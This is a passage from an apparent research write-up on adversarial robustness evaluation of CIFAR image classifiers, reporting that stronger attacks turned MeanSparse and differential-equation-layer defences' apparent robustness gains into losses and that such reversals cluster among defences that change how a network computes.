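| CIFAR-10, RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The stronger attack turned all three gains into losses. It lowered robust accuracy by 2.2 to 3.1 points, several times the seed spread or the sampling error. Better versions of the usual attacks would not have exposed the problem. Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran their improved PGD on a CIFAR-100 MeanSparse network, and its robust accuracy was still 44.31% under their strongest combination.

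An earlier defence had failed in a similar way. It added a layer based on differential equations to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy, and the modified network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made on the original network then lowered its accuracy to 64.20%.

The leaderboard suggests that such reversals are more likely when a defense changes how the network computes its answer. Stronger attacks lowered the AutoAttack figure by more than 0.13 points for only five of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries, and all five make such a change: the two MeanSparse networks, the one with the differential-equation layer, a mixture of two networks, and one with an unusual activation function. For networks that differ only in how they were trained, AutoAttack's known error is smaller than the seed spread.
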